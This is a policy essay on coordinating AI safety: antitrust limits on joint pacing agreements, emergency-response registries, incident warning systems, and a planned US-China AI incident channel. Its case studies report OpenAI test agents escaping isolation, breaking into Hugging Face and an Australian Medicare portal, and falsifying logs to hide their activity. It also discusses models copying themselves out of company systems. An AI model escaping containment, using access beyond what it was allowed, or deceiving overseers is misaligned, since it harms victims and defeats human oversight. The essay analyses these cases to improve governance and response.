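The AI companies have asked for more certainty about antitrust law. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads Amodei's first essay as a request for an antitrust waiver to discuss joint limits. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026),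 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast they develop AI could easily move on to discussing which products to delay or how much to charge. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's competition division, says that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. This is true of shared tests and warnings, but it doesn't help with an agreement on pace. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow new capabilities or whether it would need special protection.

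A narrow permission would be safer than a broad exemption. Companies can already describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The current head of its competition division has also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. But a favourable answer from the department wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

Congress could give stronger protection by putting officials in charge of the talks, as it has allowed in other industries. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials ran the meetings, and the companies had a defence against antitrust claims only for actions taken under the approved plan. A similar arrangement for AI might let developers agree on a waiting period, forbid them from discussing prices or customers,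 and expire on a set date.

A law that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would avoid the problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. It could also impose the penalty that, in the game, makes a commitment easier to keep. The fine would have to be large enough, however, since the $1 million that Illinois can charge for a first violation would not deter a developer that expected to earn $500 million by releasing a model early.

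## Whether the bodies can act together in an emergency and across rival powers

A fine can discourage a developer from releasing a model too early, but it comes long after the harm. In an emergency people have days or hours, and no organisation has everything it needs to respond. A hospital might notice an intruder in its network without knowing that it is an AI agent, while the developer that could switch the agent off might not know that it has escaped. They can help each other only if one of them raises the alarm.

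### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how differently coordination in an emergency can go. One was the July attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | June |
| Someone noticed | By 16 July | August |
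| The victim knew | By 16 July | September |
| Longest possible delay before the victim knew | 5 days | About 4 months |

Hugging Face found the intruders itself and announced the attack three days after it ended, but only OpenAI could switch off its own agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then acted to contain them. It reached that conclusion nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

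OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which may be one reason a careful account took so long. Such detailed reports help prevent the next incident but come too late to stop the current one. Victims and other developers first need a short, early warning, even if it is partly wrong. OpenAI's first disclosure in July, for example, was enough to make Anthropic search its own test records and discover other break-ins.

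The Medicare case went much worse. The agent's access came to light only in August, and the Australian government wasn't notified until September. Until then, the government had no reason to check what the agent had seen or changed. The access also came before the attack on Hugging Face, so if OpenAI had spotted it immediately, it would have had at least ten days' warning that its agents were reaching systems they shouldn't.

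A strict reporting deadline would not have solved this. Deadlines like the 72 hours in Illinois normally start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can take months and still report on time. The report also goes to the authority that made the rule, and neither Illinois nor the European Commission would have had to tell the Australian government. A better rule would require developers to search their logs regularly and warn victims directly, in whatever country they are.

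### What safety policies leave out

Most frontier developers have a policy on when a model is too dangerous to release. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention (tests, release decisions and limits on use) and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed.

Mengesha still considers prevention the most important investment, but even very reliable prevention fails eventually. Suppose safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous events, and each event is independent of the others. After 69 events, the chance that at least one has got through is

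1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50

or about one half.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have triggers that tighten their safeguards when a model becomes more capable. But these triggers mostly prompt action inside one company and treat each kind of danger separately. Mengesha found no explicit triggers or response plans for cases such as a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biosafety controls, or a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but then fails to improve itself. People might therefore have to discuss such cases for the first time during the crisis.

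He thinks this neglect has an economic cause. A developer that keeps staff on standby, or commits to switching off a profitable product, pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. A vague plan also leaves the developer more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. And if it sets a trigger too low, people will learn to ignore the warnings after repeated false alarms.

Mengesha also cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments on uncertain thresholds. Developers can't easily agree on where the danger begins, but they could remove at least one source of uncertainty by telling each other what they would do if they thought they had reached that point.

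### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's remedy is a registry of emergency plans run by a public authority. It would work as follows:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses a set of possible emergencies and describes the harm each could do.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for these emergencies. A plan has an "if-then" form, giving the event that would trigger action, the action itself, and the staff and money set aside for it.
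3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The participants practise the plans in exercises. The panel uses the results, along with lessons from real incidents, to update the emergencies on its list.

All the plans would be dated and follow a standard format, so that nobody could quietly rewrite one after an incident. The authority could publish the list of emergencies but keep the plans confidential, since an attacker would learn a lot from them.

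Suppose one of the emergencies is an agent that breaks into another company during a test. OpenAI might promise to stop all its test agents within an hour of learning that one had escaped. Hugging Face might promise to publish signs of the intrusion, and a cloud provider to disconnect any machine that a developer identified. Each plan is sensible, but OpenAI and the cloud provider would not act until someone worked out whose agent it was. The registry could close this gap by asking every developer to check its own tests within hours of such an alert. In July, such a check might have eliminated most of the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery.

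Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. A bond works only if outsiders can tell that the trigger has occurred. A company that promises to act on "credible evidence" of lost control can always claim the evidence wasn't credible, whereas a confirmed connection to an outside network is much harder to dispute.

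The registry could also fail. Mengesha warns that the panel might choose the wrong emergencies, that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, and that everyone might mistake a filed plan for preparation. Companies or officials might also steer the choice of scenarios to serve their own interests. He still argues that an imperfect scheme adopted soon is better than a perfect one adopted later, because institutions need practice. This is convincing as long as the early scheme can change. Otherwise a weak registry could block a better one, a risk Cihon and colleagues saw in central bodies.

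Mengesha doesn't expect a global registry, given how little rival governments trust each other. He would start with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries such as the United States and Britain, or groups of developers. These could link up later if their procedures were compatible.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

An emergency plan is of little use if warnings don't reach the people who can act on them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearing house for warnings about models that developers use internally. Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send it reports in a common format. Its staff would judge how serious each report was and pass it to one of four specialist groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group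 would have instructions ready for steps such as isolating a network or withdrawing access.

The clearing house would sort reports partly by how much damage a misbehaving model could do. Mehta estimates this with three factors:

damage potential = C × A × R

C is the computation used in training the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a model with C = 100, A = 0.9 and R = 0.01 scores 0.9. If it gets onto the internet and its reach rises to 0.5, it scores 45, fifty times as much.

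Because the formula multiplies the factors, a powerful model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero. OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated in July, so a clearing house that trusted the isolation would have ranked them among the lowest risks. To prevent this, Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models, though it would have to be fairly high to make a difference.

In the United States, the two obvious candidates to run the clearing house are the country's AI testing centre and the bureau that handles export controls. Mehta points out that neither had the power to require incident reports. The president's task force later announced, in October, that developers must report security incidents.

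### Three older warning systems

Mengesha draws on warning systems from public health, nuclear power and American infrastructure. Each solves a different problem.

| System | Problem it addresses | Main difficulty in copying it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A government delays telling others about an outbreak | A company, not a government, usually knows first |
| International nuclear event scale | People don't know how serious an accident is | AI incidents don't yet fit agreed categories |
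| US sector risk management agencies | Companies don't know which agency to call | One model can affect many sectors at once |

The health regulations bind nearly every state. When a government learns of an urgent event, it has 48 hours to assess whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

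These questions would be easy to adapt to AI. The Hugging Face attack was serious and unexpected, and agents that can break into one company can probably break into others abroad. So a government could have sent a warning without knowing why the agents attacked. But developers would first need to tell the government about such incidents.

The nuclear event scale runs from 0 to 7, and each step up is roughly ten times as severe. Three Mile Island was a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. A shared scale lets a minister in Seoul understand at once how worried colleagues in Paris are. But a rating's accuracy depends on the information available. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident a 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. An early rating for an AI incident should therefore come with a statement of how uncertain it is.

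In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead federal agency, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for electricity. The agency keeps in regular contact with companies, so they know whom to call. But when criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in 2021, the company called the FBI, which brought in the federal cybersecurity agency. That agency's acting head told senators he didn't think Colonial would have contacted it if the FBI hadn't. A rogue AI agent that affected a bank, a hospital and a power company on the same day would involve three lead agencies, and somebody would have to decide which was in charge.

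Mengesha also argues that AI incidents may move too fast, and do too much damage, for governments to learn from one accident after another, which is how the older systems improved over decades.

### What happened to the health rules in Covid-19

Covid-19 was the hardest test of the health regulations. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January. Its emergency committee was divided when it met later that month, and the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the declaration could have come at least a week earlier.

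Many governments then did little until March, even though the declaration was the highest alert the WHO could legally issue at the time. The regulations required states to share information, but gave the WHO no power to punish a state that delayed or to make others act.

They also failed to protect countries that reported promptly. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and quickly announced it. Within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, which gave the next country to find a variant a good reason to delay reporting it. A developer that promptly reports an escaped agent might likewise face lawsuits and lose customers, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids both. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that report early, without excusing the carelessness that led to the incident.

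### Waiting for a crisis

Governments may not agree on much until something terrible happens. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid progress only once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. They argue that the United States and China put national advantage first, other countries fear losing access to the technology, and international institutions lack both technical skill and the power to enforce rules. A crisis might change this in a way better summits won't, because it forces quick decisions and makes them harder to block.

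Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises lead to better rules when people can build on existing institutions and expertise. Their historical cases include Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 explosion until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By that September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. The 2008 financial crisis likewise led to the Financial Stability Board and to stricter international standards for banks. The board fits the finding because it grew out of a forum that had existed since 1999. Wilkinson and colleagues include Covid-19 among their cautionary cases.

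They don't want a crisis, and they accept that a badly prepared world would probably get bad rules out of one. They therefore recommend that governments and companies:

- draft treaties in advance, in separate parts that states can adopt quickly, and agree on which AI risks are unacceptable
- give national AI safety institutes formal powers and money for responding to a crisis, and define the conditions that trigger government emergency powers
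- build technical tools for shutting models down or repairing them quickly
- set up private channels between diplomats and between experts, like the telephone links of the Cold War
- improve the sharing of information between companies and governments, since companies hold most of the evidence
- plan how to explain an AI crisis to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party

If an escaped AI agent cut off electricity in Shanghai, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether the outage was an accident or an American attack.

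The Hugging Face attack was a small test of Wilkinson and colleagues' argument. Within four months, leaders had issued the Call for Control, six American companies had signed the White House Accord, and nine governments had signed the Paris Declaration. None of these texts is binding. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the attack wasn't serious enough to break the deadlock. They may be right, but they could say the same after almost any crisis that failed to produce a treaty.

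More seriously, the argument holds only if people can recover from the crisis. After banks and reactors failed, governments could still write new rules. If the first AI crisis were a complete loss of control, there might be nobody left with the power to use the treaties diplomats had prepared. There is still a strong case for preparing, since the same preparations would help in smaller crises, but not for waiting until a crisis to act.

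### Competing institutions

Rivalry can also split governments between separate institutions. Guey and colleagues drew on the theory of competitive regime creation from *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. The process begins when a group of states, sometimes with private allies, dislikes an existing institution's rules or practices. If the group can't change the institution from within, it may move the issue to a friendlier one or, if no suitable one exists, create its own.

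Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the International Energy Agency gave too little attention to renewable power, so in 2009 they led the founding of a competing body, the International Renewable Energy Agency. Such competition can be healthy. The older agency now gives renewables far more attention, though falling prices would probably have led it to do so anyway.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization only partly fits the theory. China clearly wants a body that the United States doesn't dominate, but AI has few binding international rules for a new body to challenge. The new organisation may do more to compete for members and influence than to oppose any particular rule.

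In an emergency, though, even friendly competition could be dangerous. Suppose a developer in one camp warned that camp's institution about an escaped AI agent that was already attacking hospitals in the other camp. The warning would help those hospitals only if someone was allowed and willing to pass it on. The camps could keep separate institutions and still agree on one format for warnings and a round-the-clock contact for receiving them.

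### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to arrange such contacts. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid and constructive. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

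*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American and Chinese texts, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026". Both texts describe an agreement to establish the channel, but neither gives a date for opening it.

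The US-China channel for AI warnings still wasn't working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. That may work when the right official is available and willing to talk. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

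It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, and news reports of the trip mention no separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' conversation doesn't seem to have opened the channel, even if it could be counted as the promised exchange.

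Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A commander who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in a minute might meet the agreement's wording while exercising little judgement.

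### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the United States expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

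The signatories say they will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. According to a State Department statement in The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, they will also set up five working groups. One deals with security and resilience and could be used to plan for emergencies. But the declaration is mainly about securing the supply of chips and materials, and it doesn't commit anyone to testing models or reporting accidents.

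When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" and not to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded to the new declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive groups. In Emerson's terms, the members are looking for other sources so that China has less power over them. If they succeed, they will also have less to lose from a break with China, so trade will do less to restrain either side. The American government was also cutting ties with China. In the same week, it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

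The camps overlap, since Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the Call for Control, which asks for an international institution. Singapore in particular might be able to pass warnings between governments that don't trust each other, provided both believed it would keep their secrets.

### What rivals can still share

Rival powers have shared warnings before. Washington and Moscow opened a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were going to help the ship, so that the Soviets would not think the aircraft were attacking their allies.

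A warning about an escaped AI agent could serve the same purpose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology whom VOA interviewed about the planned channel, suggested it cover agents that enter systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents from deliberate attacks and involve the two presidents quickly if an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons.

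Researchers from the two sides also continue to work together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) was led from Beijing and Cambridge, with contributors from Chinese companies and Western organisations. It calls for joint work on safety tests, verification, incident response, the governance of agents and open models, and training for countries with less expertise. It leaves out military AI, which probably made the report easier to write.

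The case that rival powers can't act together in an emergency rests partly on past crises in which Chinese officials didn't take American calls. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese officials didn't answer the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A direct telephone link between the two militaries had existed since 2008, but a link doesn't help if one side won't answer for fear of looking weak.

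Secrecy is another obstacle. A warning can reveal that a government has a more powerful model than its rival thought, or that it cannot control that model. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Bessent presents America's lead as its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he is unlikely to share anything that might narrow that lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official also quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the two countries' relationship allows.

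These objections are much stronger against some kinds of cooperation than others. A government can report that an agent has escaped, and which addresses the agent is using, without explaining how the model was trained. It can also describe how it contains agents during testing. Sharing its tests for biological weapons would be harder, because they could show a rival what to try. A joint limit on training would need inspections that neither side accepts.

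Even a narrow warning has to be worth sending. Let p be the chance that, without a warning, the rival finds the intrusion and mistakes it for an attack. Let L be the damage from the rival's response, and c the cost of admitting the accident. A government that looks only at its own interests should send the warning if

p × L > c

If L is 100 and c is 5, the warning is worth sending once p, the chance of discovery, is above 5 percent. Silence is risky when an agent attacks a company with good logs, because discovery is likely, but it may look safer when the agent enters a government portal unnoticed, as in Australia. So a country that wants honest warnings from its rivals should first get better at detecting intrusions itself.

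Triolo notes that before either government could warn the other, it would also need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some governments may have unpublished emergency plans, but these are of little help to foreign officials who need to know whom to call.

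A channel between two governments would also leave out everyone else. If it had been open in June and OpenAI had found the intrusion into the Medicare portal the day it happened, the United States could have told China without telling Australia.
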